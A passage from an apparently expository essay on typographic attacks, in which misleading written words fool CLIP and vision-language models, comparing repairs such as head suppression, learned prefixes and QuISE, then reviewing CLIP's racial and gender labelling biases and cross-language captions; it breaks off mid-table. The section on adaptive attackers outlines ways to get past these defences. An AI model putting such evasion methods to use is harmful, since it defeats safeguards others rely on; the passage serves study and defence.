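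Westerhoff and colleagues found that adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question helped even less, leaving the VLMs about as vulnerable as before.

An instruction to ignore text may work better if it reaches the image encoder. In an ordinary VLM with a separate encoder, the instruction reaches only the language model, after the encoder has combined the word and the object in its output. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes written instructions along with the image. Telling it to ignore text made it more robust when ImageNet pictures had the name of another class written across the middle.

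### Was the right label missing?

One could object that CLIP was never really wrong. The picture showed an apple with a note that read "iPod", but the label set had no entry for that combination, so the model had to choose between two incomplete descriptions.

This defence of CLIP is reasonable because CLIP was trained to match images to captions, and someone who posted that photograph might well have written "iPod" underneath. The user is partly at fault for treating a model that matches captions as if it named objects.

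But a missing label can't explain the differences between encoders, because all 99 models in SCAM chose between the same pairs of labels. Among the models that were at least 97% accurate without the word in the image, accuracy with it ranged from 32% to 92%. Adding the missing labels would also be impractical, since SCAM's objects and words alone could form 135,960 combinations.

The objection is even weaker for VLMs, because the question specifies what they should report. When a RIO-Bench question is about which object is present, "traffic sign" is a complete and correct answer, whatever words someone has added to the picture.

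RIO-Bench also includes open-ended questions, which ask the model to name the objects it can see. When the photograph contained a misleading word, Qwen3-VL's score on these questions fell from 58.7 to 29.4, and Llama 3.2 Vision's fell from 57.6 to 13.0. These drops are weaker evidence against the objection than the multiple-choice results, because the scoring subtracts points for any answer that resembles the misleading word. A model that correctly reported a traffic sign and the words "fire hydrant" would lose points, as would one that reported an actual hydrant.

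### Results from 2026

CLIP-style encoders were still vulnerable to typographic attacks in 2026. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five encoders trained on LAION-2B before changing some of their attention heads to try to make them more robust. On four sets of pictures with misleading words, the unmodified encoders labeled the picture with the written word in 31% to 53% of cases. The largest encoder was not consistently better than the smallest.

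The same study tested seven open VLMs from 2025 on RIO-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Without any repair, their accuracy on pictures with misleading words ranged from 44.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 70.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored lower, at 65.0%, and InternVL3.5 also did worse with 14 billion parameters (53.1%) than with 8 billion (58.2%). These results are a poor guide to the leading commercial models at the end of 2026, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted SCAM's sticky notes much better than most open models.

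*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that commercial models still read differently from people, although it doesn't measure attacks. The researchers made 300 images in which one text, drawn in sharp outlines, lay over another in soft shading. People could read both. Six recent commercial models mostly read the outlined text about as well as people did, but almost never read all of the shaded text. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, neither people nor models could read the outlined text, but the models could read the shaded text.

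## How written words reach the encoder's output, and the repairs

A typographic attack on CLIP works only if information about the written word reaches the image's embedding, so one way to repair the encoder is to find the route and block it. In a vision transformer, that information starts out in the vectors for a few image patches, and only attention heads can carry it from there to the class token, which becomes the embedding.

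Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the layers at which information about a written word enters the class token. They took images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and wrote the name of a wrong class on each. At every layer of five OpenCLIP encoders, they fitted two linear classifiers to the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object improved gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose steeply and exceeded 99% at the last layer. Word accuracy tended to rise after attention heads and fall after the blocks of neurons that follow them.

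The encoder may process the letters earlier than this, in the patches. Wang and Ma report that a word's spelling and its meaning compete in the early layers. CLIP can also read strings that were probably not in its training data. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, rendered 20,000 random strings of letters as images. CLIP matched 61.8% of them to the right string, compared with 76.4% for real words, so its reading does not depend entirely on a word's meaning.

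### How Dyslexify finds the heads

To find heads that respond to text, Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. They then scored each head h by how much of its attention went to the text:

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in \text{text}} a^h_t(x)}{\sum_{t} a^h_t(x)}$$

Here $a^h_t(x)$ is the weight that the class token gives patch t of image x. The top sum covers only patches with text, and the bottom sum covers all patches. Neither sum includes the class token's attention to itself. If the class token in one head gives 10% of its attention to itself, 60% to the text and 30% to the rest of the picture, that image adds 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 to the head's score.

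In the smallest encoder, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word became easy to predict from the class token only after the layers with these heads.

The selection procedure goes down the ranking, switching off one head at a time, and keeps a head off if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest encoder and between 24 and 29 in each of the others, never more than about a tenth of the total.

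Dyslexify then zeroes out what the selected heads add to the class token and changes nothing else, so the heads still pass information between patches. The method needs labelled images to measure accuracy, but no training. On one Nvidia H200 chip, a search with the full ImageNet-100 training set took about an hour for the smallest encoder and nearly seven hours for a larger one. Hufe and colleagues report that a search with a much smaller sample finds nearly the same heads. The edited encoder runs no slower than the original.

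### Evidence that these heads carry the attack

A head can attend to text without passing on its content, so Hufe and colleagues changed the attention of the selected heads directly. They set the class token's attention to itself to a value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α. At α = 1, a head passes nothing from the patches to the class token. The higher α was, the less effect misleading words had. Since the pictures and all the encoder's weights stayed the same, the selected heads must carry at least part of the attack's effect.

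The highest-scoring head in the smallest encoder also seems to be mostly inactive when an image contains no text. On ImageNet-100 images without added words, its attention to the patches fell into a low group and a high group. The images in the high group contained watermarks and copyright tags.

On three collections of photographs with handwritten notes, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, although it had selected the heads using computer-generated text. Accuracy on three ordinary datasets changed by less than 1 point in nearly every case. The largest loss was 1.7 points, on the dataset of aircraft models.

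Hufe and colleagues also tested Dyslexify on a CLIP model for skin images. On one dataset, adding a misleading word to the images lowered the model's accuracy at detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. An encoder that can't recognize words is well suited to skin images, because a word in the picture is unlikely to help with the diagnosis. X-rays are a harder case, since they often contain markers such as the letter "R".

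### Scoring heads without class labels

Two 2026 papers by one research group, from July and November, score heads by what they extract from the text as well as by how much attention they pay to it. Both papers use the same formula. Let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to patch j in some head, $v_j$ the vector that the head extracts from that patch, and u a direction in the head's output space. The head's total output along u is

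$$F(u)=\sum_j a_j\,(v_j\cdot u)$$

If $s_j$ is the raw score that the head turns into the attention weight $a_j$, then the effect of raising it slightly is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,\big(v_j\cdot u-F(u)\big)$$

The effect is positive when patch j contributes more along u than the head's weighted average. To get a score between 0 and 1, the method sets negative effects to zero, averages the rest over the patches with text ($M_{text}$) and over all other patches ($M_{rest}$), and computes

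$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{M_{text}}{M_{text}+M_{rest}}$$

The name stands for "normalized text attribution score". In an invented example, a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a patch with text, 0.3 to a dog and 0.2 to grass. If the three patches contribute 2, 0 and 0 along u, then F = 1. Only the text has a positive effect, 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so the score is 1. If they contribute 0, 2 and 1 instead, F = 0.8 and only the dog and the grass have positive effects, so the score is 0. Dyslexify's formula gives 0.5 in both cases because it uses only attention.

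In the July paper, Liu and colleagues draw the directions at random, 16 for every dimension of the head's output, and average the scores. The average roughly measures how much attention the text receives and how different the text patches are from the head's overall output. It can't show which concept the text activates, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite, but it is enough to find useful heads. The method selects any head in the last fifth of the layers that scores more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, then sets α to 1.

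The search requires the location of the text, which is known because the method adds the text itself. It doesn't require labels for what the images show. It uses 1,280 images and takes between 7.5 and 46 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. Averaged over the five encoders, accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading words, rose from 55.1% to 71.7%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell by about half a point. In one of the larger encoders, lowering the threshold to half a standard deviation made almost no difference, but raising it to two standard deviations left only four heads and lost much of the gain.

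### Heads whose images have only text in common

The second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces random directions with learned ones. For each later layer, the researchers trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder that keeps the features of different heads separate. They trained on ImageNet images without labels for 30 rounds, using a tenth of the images at a time. This takes far more work than the July method, but it makes a second score possible.

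For a feature c, let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the CLIP embeddings of images that activate it, scaled to length 1. The Clarity Score is their average similarity:

$$CS(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}x_i\cdot x_j$$

A feature scores high on clarity when the images it responds to look alike, as they do for a feature for Siamese cats. A feature for printed letters scores low because it may respond to a book cover, a bottle and a watermarked landscape, which have little else in common. The method selects heads whose features have an average clarity more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. It needs no labels or added text.

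Liu and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 46.9 percentage points with the Clarity Score. The largest gain came from one encoder, ViT-H/14, which rose from 39.4% to 86.2% on a small set of photographs collected by Materzyńska and colleagues. Other gains were often between 10 and 25 points. The smallest, 6.4 points on a set of 110 photographs, could be due to chance. The reported loss of up to 1% on ordinary images is an average over the five encoders, but the largest encoder lost 3.3 points.

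To reduce this loss, they added a gate that switches off a selected head only when it is unusually active. If $\varphi$ is the length of the vector that a head adds to the class token, the gate applies when

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of φ on images without text, and θ is a threshold. The gate cut the largest encoder's loss from 3.3 points to 0.4, and the average loss to 0.2. It also gave up some of the protection. Average accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs was 76.8% with the gate and 82.4% without it.

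The November paper also has the best controls. For each encoder, Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of heads, each as large as the selected set and from the same layers. On average, this changed accuracy under attack by −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the heads chosen for low clarity raised accuracy under attack by 12.8 to 23.3 points. For the largest encoder, though, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected set.

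Another control replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes. The nTAS rankings barely changed in a small encoder (a correlation of 0.98 with the original ranking) and changed somewhat more in a larger one (0.79). Heads with high scores therefore respond to anything that looks like writing, readable or not.

nTAS does not need the learned features, since a direct calculation without them predicted the effect of switching off each head slightly better. The features do help with the Clarity Score, which made the best predictions. But that score became useless for ViT-H/14 when the scoring images all contained one of only five words, because CLIP places images with the same word close together, which makes a text feature look coherent. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, solved the problem.

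### Earlier repairs

The first repairs did not look for the components that carry the text. Materzyńska and colleagues worked on CLIP's finished embeddings. They trained a matrix W that reduces each embedding from 512 numbers to 256, and compared Wx with Wt instead of x with t. Training rewarded W for keeping photographs close to their class names, with or without a word written on them, and penalised it for matching the written words. A further term,

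$$\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

kept the remaining directions at right angles to each other, where I is the identity matrix. Without this term, ImageNet accuracy collapsed to 12.9%.

With W, accuracy on the paper's 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, a much larger loss than the later methods cause. The reverse version of W, which keeps the written content, worked best with only 64 dimensions, so CLIP seems to represent written content in a fairly small part of its embedding space.

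In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) train one artificial word to go before every class name and leave the image encoder unchanged. The added word changes the embeddings of the names and so moves the category boundaries, but the image's embedding still encodes the word written in the image. Presumably the new boundaries depend less on the directions that encode spelling. An additional training objective keeps the names close to their original meanings. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9% with this objective and to 55.4% without it.

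*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) suppresses features in CLIP's last layer. It finds these features by comparing ImageNet-100 images with copies that have misleading words on them, then adds others to the set that point in similar directions. The results were close to those of the learned prefix. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, suppressing the features scored 79% and the prefix scored 83%. Combining them scored 88%, so they probably don't remove exactly the same influence.

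Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, describe a 2022 method called PAINT, which trains the model further on a task it does badly and then blends the old and new weights:

$$w=(1-\lambda)\,w_{old}+\lambda\,w_{new}$$

A larger λ should improve the new skill more but also raise the risk of weakening the old ones. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor the two papers by Liu and colleagues include PAINT in their comparisons.

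The table gives accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs before and after each repair. Where a study tested five encoders, the numbers are averages. The numbers for the learned prefix come from Liu and colleagues' July comparison.

| Repair | Idea | Accuracy under attack | Cost | Encoders tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | Remove written content from the embedding | 49.4% → 77.2% | 6.3 points on ImageNet, nearly all reading | One CLIP model |
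| Azuma and Matsui | Put a learned word before class names | 51.3% → 67.8% | 0.1 points on ImageNet-100, training with labels | Five OpenCLIP models |
| Joseph and colleagues | Suppress text features | 54% → 79% | A trained sparse autoencoder | A CLIP vision transformer |
| Hufe and colleagues | Block heads that attend to text | 51.2% → 70.7% | Up to 1.7 points on ordinary datasets, 9 to 31 points in reading | Five OpenCLIP models |
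| Liu and colleagues, July | Block heads chosen with random directions | 51.3% → 78.7% | 0.5 points on ImageNet-100 | Five OpenCLIP models |
| Liu and colleagues, November | Block heads with low clarity | 45.6% → 82.4% | 1.0 point on ImageNet-100, training without labels | Five OpenCLIP models |

These numbers don't support a strict ranking. The two papers by Liu and colleagues used the same five encoders but started from different accuracies, 51.3% and 45.6%, so their tests can't have been identical. The order also depends on the photographs. When Hufe and colleagues compared the repairs on ViT-L, the learned prefix beat Dyslexify by 22 points on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs but lost to it by 9 points on RTA-100.

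Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which uses a text detector to find writing and blurs it until it is unreadable. On ImageNet-100 images with misleading words, this was more accurate than Dyslexify for all five encoders, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are off. Computer-generated text is probably also easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note. Still, someone who only wants a more robust classifier may not need to know which heads carry the text.

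### The cost of not reading

An encoder that ignores writing is a poor choice for road signs, documents and packaging. On a packet of tea, the word "tea" may be the best evidence of what is inside. The small losses on ImageNet-100 are a poor guide to how well such an encoder would handle these images, because most of the dataset's classes are recognisable without text.

Hufe and colleagues measured how much reading ability Dyslexify removes by having each encoder choose the right word for photographs of single printed words. With a short list of possible words, Dyslexify lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest encoder and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest. They therefore recommend it only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Materzyńska and colleagues' matrix removed CLIP's reading ability almost completely. CLIP's accuracy in matching pictures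 of real words to the right word out of about 20,000 fell from 76.3% to 1.4%.

In the November paper, Liu and colleagues leave the encoder's lost ability to read to future work. Their gate probably doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves a head unchanged when there is no text and switches it off when there is a lot, which is when a user might want the encoder to read.

Whether text is misleading or useful depends on the question, so a better repair would take the question into account. The encoder in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* can represent either the object or the text in a picture, depending on its instruction. Waseda and colleagues train VLMs on questions about the same scenes, some where the text is misleading and some where it is useful, so that the models learn when to use it. They argue that earlier defences gain robustness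 mainly by making models less sensitive to text in general.

Westerhoff and colleagues note that the larger language models that made LLaVA harder to fool also made it better at reading. But they cite a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues that found the opposite relationship, so reading well is not enough to ensure that a model is hard to fool.

### Repairs inside a full VLM

Dyslexify blocks text only from reaching the class token, which many VLMs don't have. The letters remain in the patches, where a language model can still read them. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method's use in VLMs.

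For VLMs, Liu and colleagues therefore set the entire output of the selected heads to zero. In the July paper, this raised average accuracy on RIO-Bench's pictures with misleading words by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points across seven models. These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to the misleading words. In the November tests, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly for 94.6% of the original pictures and 49.9% of those with the mildest misleading words. The repair raised accuracy on the latter to 52.3%.

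Even these small gains may not depend on finding the right heads. When Liu and colleagues switched off a random set of heads in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on the easy and medium questions improved as much as it did with the selected heads off. Switching off the selected heads did better only on the hardest questions, by 28 answers out of 3,166. InternVL3.5's accuracy hardly changed. The evidence that particular heads carry the attack is therefore good for CLIP's class token but weak for VLMs.

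Lu and colleagues got much larger gains by editing the picture instead of the model. They first compared two kinds of edit on 600 attacked pictures. Changes that kept the words readable, such as a different font or a slight blur, raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changes that replaced or removed the words' meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for pictures without an attack.

The QuISE method works with any VLM, including those available only through a company's servers. It asks the VLM which text in the picture might affect the answer, then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different, irrelevant words. If the VLM gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the VLM's answer for the original picture.

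Suppose a picture shows a clock with a note that reads "taxi". When asked what the object is, the VLM should say "clock" for both copies, so QuISE returns that answer. When asked what the note says, the VLM should read a different word in each copy, so QuISE goes back to the original picture and answers "taxi".

On 8,558 attacked pictures, QuISE raised accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused, depending on the model, and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. More than half of the pictures came from one collection in which a VLM had chosen the misleading words. On photographs of real sticky notes, GPT-4.1-mini was already 99.1% accurate without QuISE, so there were almost no errors to correct.

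QuISE also makes the model worse at reading text, though less so than deleting the text would. On questions that require reading text in ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score. With only one edited copy and no check for agreement, it kept 40%. The method needs several extra calls to the VLM for each question and separate programs to find and redraw the text, so it may be too slow for a robot or a car.

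### An attacker who knows about the defence

Security researchers usually test a defence against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Hufe and colleagues did not, and argue that this test isn't feasible because written words don't provide a gradient for an attacker to follow. That argument isn't convincing, because even without a gradient an attacker can try thousands of words, fonts, sizes and positions on a copy of the repaired encoder and keep whatever works. Goh and colleagues found their best attacks on the original CLIP partly by searching through class names in this way.

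Such a search has plenty left to find. After the July repair, ViT-H/14 still labeled 14.4% of the pictures in RTA-100 with the written word, down from 42.0%, even though nobody had chosen those words to get past the repair.

Liu and colleagues say in the November paper that they tested a fixed defence against a fixed set of attacks. They suggest that an attacker might use heavily warped or very faint lettering, or look for text that works through heads the method did not select. QuISE keeps the VLM's original answer when it can't locate any text that matters, so lettering that the VLM can read but the text detector misses would get through. Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on existing collections of attacks, and Materzyńska and colleagues also used photographs made without their repair in mind. The accuracies in these studies therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defence, and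 are probably too high for those who do.

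## Categories of people and categories in other languages

When class names describe people, a badly placed category boundary can cause a model to give someone an insulting label or label them a suspect, even without an attacker. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", which introduced CLIP, reports tests for this problem.

### "Thief", "gorilla" and "child"

Radford and colleagues had CLIP sort 10,000 photographs by class name. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by age, gender and race. Fourteen of the names combined FairFace's seven racial categories with its two genders. The researchers added seven more because they could cause harm: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP had no good reason to choose any of these seven, because every photograph showed a person and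 a face can't show whether someone steals.

It put 4.9% of the faces in a non-human class. It also put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women in a crime-related class. The rates varied a great deal by race:

| FairFace category | Crime-related class | Non-human class |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
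| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label almost twice as often as faces from any other group. White faces had the highest rate of crime-related labels, which is harder to explain by stereotypes. Part of the cause may be the word "White". When CLIP had to name people's race, it was right for 58.3% of the White faces and 91.3% of the others. A linear classifier fitted to CLIP's embeddings was right for 93.4% of the White faces, so the image encoder had kept the information. If a label containing "White" is a poor match for White faces, other labels on the list, such as "thief", can more easily score higher.

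Error rates were highest for children, so Radford and colleagues added a "child" class and ran the test again. The table gives the share of faces assigned to either a crime-related or a non-human class.

| Age | Original label set | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
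| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The original names described men and women, so none suited a six-year-old, and CLIP assigned whichever was closest. Once the list included "child", CLIP gave that name to most of those faces, much as "husky" covered part of the space between "dog" and "wolf". The photographs and the encoder stayed the same. The new name made little difference for adults because it doesn't describe them.

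*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) calls the choice of class names "class design", and points out that any developer can define a class and CLIP will return some result. Whoever writes the label set therefore decides where the boundary between a child and a suspect lies, perhaps without realising that there is one. Deleting "criminal" would have been a better repair than adding "child", since a photograph of a face cannot show that someone is a criminal. But it would repair only that label set, because the model would still associate some faces with "criminal" if another developer used the label.

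The same researchers also tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress. They gave it 300 occupations as possible labels and kept every label above a minimum probability. At a minimum of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the minimum to 0.5% also produced "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Another label set consisted of labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image services had returned for the photographs. From this set, CLIP assigned "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men, though it assigned "judge" more often to women. "Brown hair" may well be accurate, but the skew is in which accurate labels CLIP assigns. It could easily learn this skew from captions if people describe women's looks more often than men's.

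### Where CLIP places blended faces

Hypodescent, or the one-drop rule, means assigning people of mixed ancestry to whichever parent's group has the lower social status. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP does this. They started with standardised photographs of American volunteers who had stated their own race or ethnicity. They then used an image generator to produce series of faces that changed, in steps of 5%, from a Black, Asian or Latino volunteer's face to that of a White volunteer of the same gender. There were 1,000 series for each of the six pairings.

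For each face, CLIP chose between two sentences, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person". The table shows how often it chose the minority group for each share of the minority volunteer's face in the blend.

| Series | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina–White women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black–White women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
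| Black–White men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian–White men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino–White men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

At the midpoint, CLIP clearly favoured the minority label for women. It favoured that label only slightly for Black–White men, and leaned towards "White" for the other two groups of men. The psychological studies that inspired the experiment found a stronger effect for men, so CLIP doesn't simply reproduce human habits. According to Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (2023), newer research found that whether people favour the minority label depends on who is asked.

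In the scores behind these choices, a face's similarity to the "White" sentence hardly changed as the face went from Black to White, while its similarity to the "Black" sentence fell. Across the six pairings, similarity to the "White" sentence also had correlations of 0.60 to 0.82 with similarity to "a photo of a person", compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority labels. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats White as the default. That would follow if people who post pictures of White people seldom write "White" in the caption.

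If one similarity is nearly constant, the boundary is in effect a threshold on the other, and small changes in wording can move it a long way. Suppose a face's similarity to "White" is always 0.28, and its similarity to "Black" falls steadily from 0.32 for the Black volunteer to 0.25 for the White one. CLIP then answers "Black" until the Black volunteer's share drops below 43%, so the midpoint counts as Black. If a different sentence raised the "White" similarity to 0.29, the threshold would be 57%, and the midpoint would count as White. (These numbers are invented, but the real averages lie in a similarly narrow range.)

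Wolfe and colleagues tested only one version of CLIP and acknowledge that other labels might give different results, so their percentages are best read as describing that version with a particular pair of sentences. However, they used the sentence form that CLIP's makers recommend, so the same boundary between categories would have applied for many users.

With "mixed race" as a third option, the faces in the middle of the Black–White male series were, on average, closest to that label. But similarity to the label was higher towards the Black end of the series, rather than peaking at the midpoint as one would expect if it measured a blend. The label therefore seems to partly mean "not White".

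The researchers also compared each face with 25 pleasant words, such as "love", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "murder". In the Black–White series, faces closer to "Black" tended to be closer to the unpleasant words, with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. The relationship reversed in the Asian–White series (−0.43 and −0.22) and almost disappeared in the Latino–White series.

Findings of demographic bias in CLIP may depend on using carefully controlled pictures. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's embeddings of faces with words for social judgements, and found demographic biases when it controlled the main features of each face. The biases were no longer apparent in two public collections of ordinary photographs, where expression, lighting and pose varied. An audit that uses ordinary photographs could miss a real bias. The result also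 suggests that a smile or a change of lighting can affect CLIP's response more than the person's race.

### What a neuron's associations can show

One neuron in CLIP's image encoder responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Goh and colleagues checked whether this association was limited to one neuron by comparing the encoder's whole response to pictures of different words. They subtracted the average response to pictures of 10,000 English words from each response. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest they observed between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror".

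Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both images show black letters on a white background. The figure of 0.52 is better evidence of an association, but it compares images of written words and doesn't directly measure how CLIP responds to photographs of Muslims.

OpenAI listed other examples when it announced the research. A "Middle East" neuron is associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron responds to Latin America, and one neuron responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

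That last neuron can't have caused the errors in the face test, in which CLIP gave 14.4% of Black faces a non-human label. The neuron belongs to a convolutional version of CLIP, and the test used a vision transformer. At most, the two findings suggest that different versions of CLIP learned similar associations from similar data.

Even within one model, a shared neuron need not lead to a wrong answer. It affects the choice between "gorilla" and "person" only if it pushes the image's embedding towards one name more than the other. If each unit of activity raises the similarity to both names by 0.3, the choice stays the same. If it raises the similarity to "gorilla" by 0.3 and to "person" by 0.1, "gorilla" gains 0.2 over "person" per unit, which other neurons must outweigh for the model to choose "person". Switching off the neuron and sorting the same faces again would test its effect directly.

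Goh and colleagues similarly warn that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't make a network prejudiced, and might even help. They suggest that their "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, could help CLIP match a hateful image to a caption that refutes it.

A model may have a harmful association even if researchers find no neuron for it, because the association could be spread over many neurons. Similarly, CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers could not find a neuron for the city.

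Examining only a neuron's strongest responses can also miss a social association. Goh and colleagues examined an "East Africa" neuron in the same way as the "Donald Trump" neuron. It responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium responses, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

### Whose words and whose pictures

CLIP's representation of geography seems to reflect an American perspective in places. Goh and colleagues found that the neurons that respond to Russia on a map also respond strongly, as a group, to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that became a white nationalist symbol in the United States. Russians probably wouldn't see it as a symbol of Russia. About 4% of the encoder's regional neurons concern Africa, which has about 15% of the world's people. This slant is unsurprising, since CLIP's captions were in English.

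Training on another language could change an encoder for several reasons. The language may have different words, its speakers may mention different things in the same picture, and the pictures on its websites may show different things. Separating these causes requires experiments that hold some of them constant.

*Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) compares captions of the same images in seven languages. The captions came from a collection in which people had described the same 3,600 images in 36 languages, all following the same instructions. GPT-4 translated the captions into English, and another program listed the objects, attributes and relations in each. Three captions in three different languages mentioned an average of 4.35 different objects, 46.0% more than the 2.98 in three captions in the same language. On average,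 any two languages had 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of their relations in common.

Translation could create false differences, for instance by giving the same thing two different English names, so Ye and colleagues merged words with similar meanings. Native speakers judged that the translations preserved more than 98% of the important visual information. The comparison also allows for ordinary differences between captions, because it compares one set of three captions with another. It can't separate the effects of language from those of culture, because most people who write Japanese captions also grew up in Japan.

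Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, found a similar pattern in 31 languages. Captions tend to mention the same things when their languages are related or spoken near each other. Captions in every language often mention people and animals, but how often they mention landscape varies widely. Japanese captions mention clothing far more often than English captions do.

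If captions in one language regularly mention a type of garment, an encoder trained on them may learn to distinguish it from other types. Ye and colleagues partly tested this by further training captioning models on captions from one language at a time, all translated into English. A model trained on captions from Japanese scored 0.27 against other captions from Japanese and 0.23 against captions originally written in English, so it had picked up some of what Japanese writers mention. But this is evidence about the model's captions, and its image encoder may not have changed much.

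Colour offers a simpler test of vocabulary, because a plain coloured square looks the same wherever it comes from. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed 957 such squares to VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked them to name each colour. All the models used the same core of 21 terms, which made up 67.7% of their answers. The rest of their vocabulary varied. GLM-4.1V, for example, called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 also used "light blue" and "dark blue".

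Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested colour naming in nine languages and found severe imbalances in favour of English and Chinese, which they attribute to the training data. A model that names colours crudely in another language may have been trained on too little text in that language, so its answers are poor evidence of how the language divides colours. They also found that the choice of language model affected colour names independently of visual processing, so a model's colour vocabulary does not show which shades its encoder can distinguish.

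### Translating the captions, or letting in more pictures

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, tested the effect of the pictures. They started with 128 million image-text pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. Developers usually filter such pairs using an existing model's scores for how well each image matches its text. If that model understands English best, the filter also discards many good pairs in other languages.

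Nguyen and colleagues translated all the captions into English and scored the pairs again, which let many more pairs from other languages pass. They then trained a small CLIP from scratch on each version of the data, for the same number of steps. The last column of the table shows each model's accuracy on photographs of common objects from the region of the world where it did worst.

| Training data | ImageNet | Worst region |
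|---|---|---|
| English pairs only | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Best-scoring original pairs | 31.6% | 68.8% |
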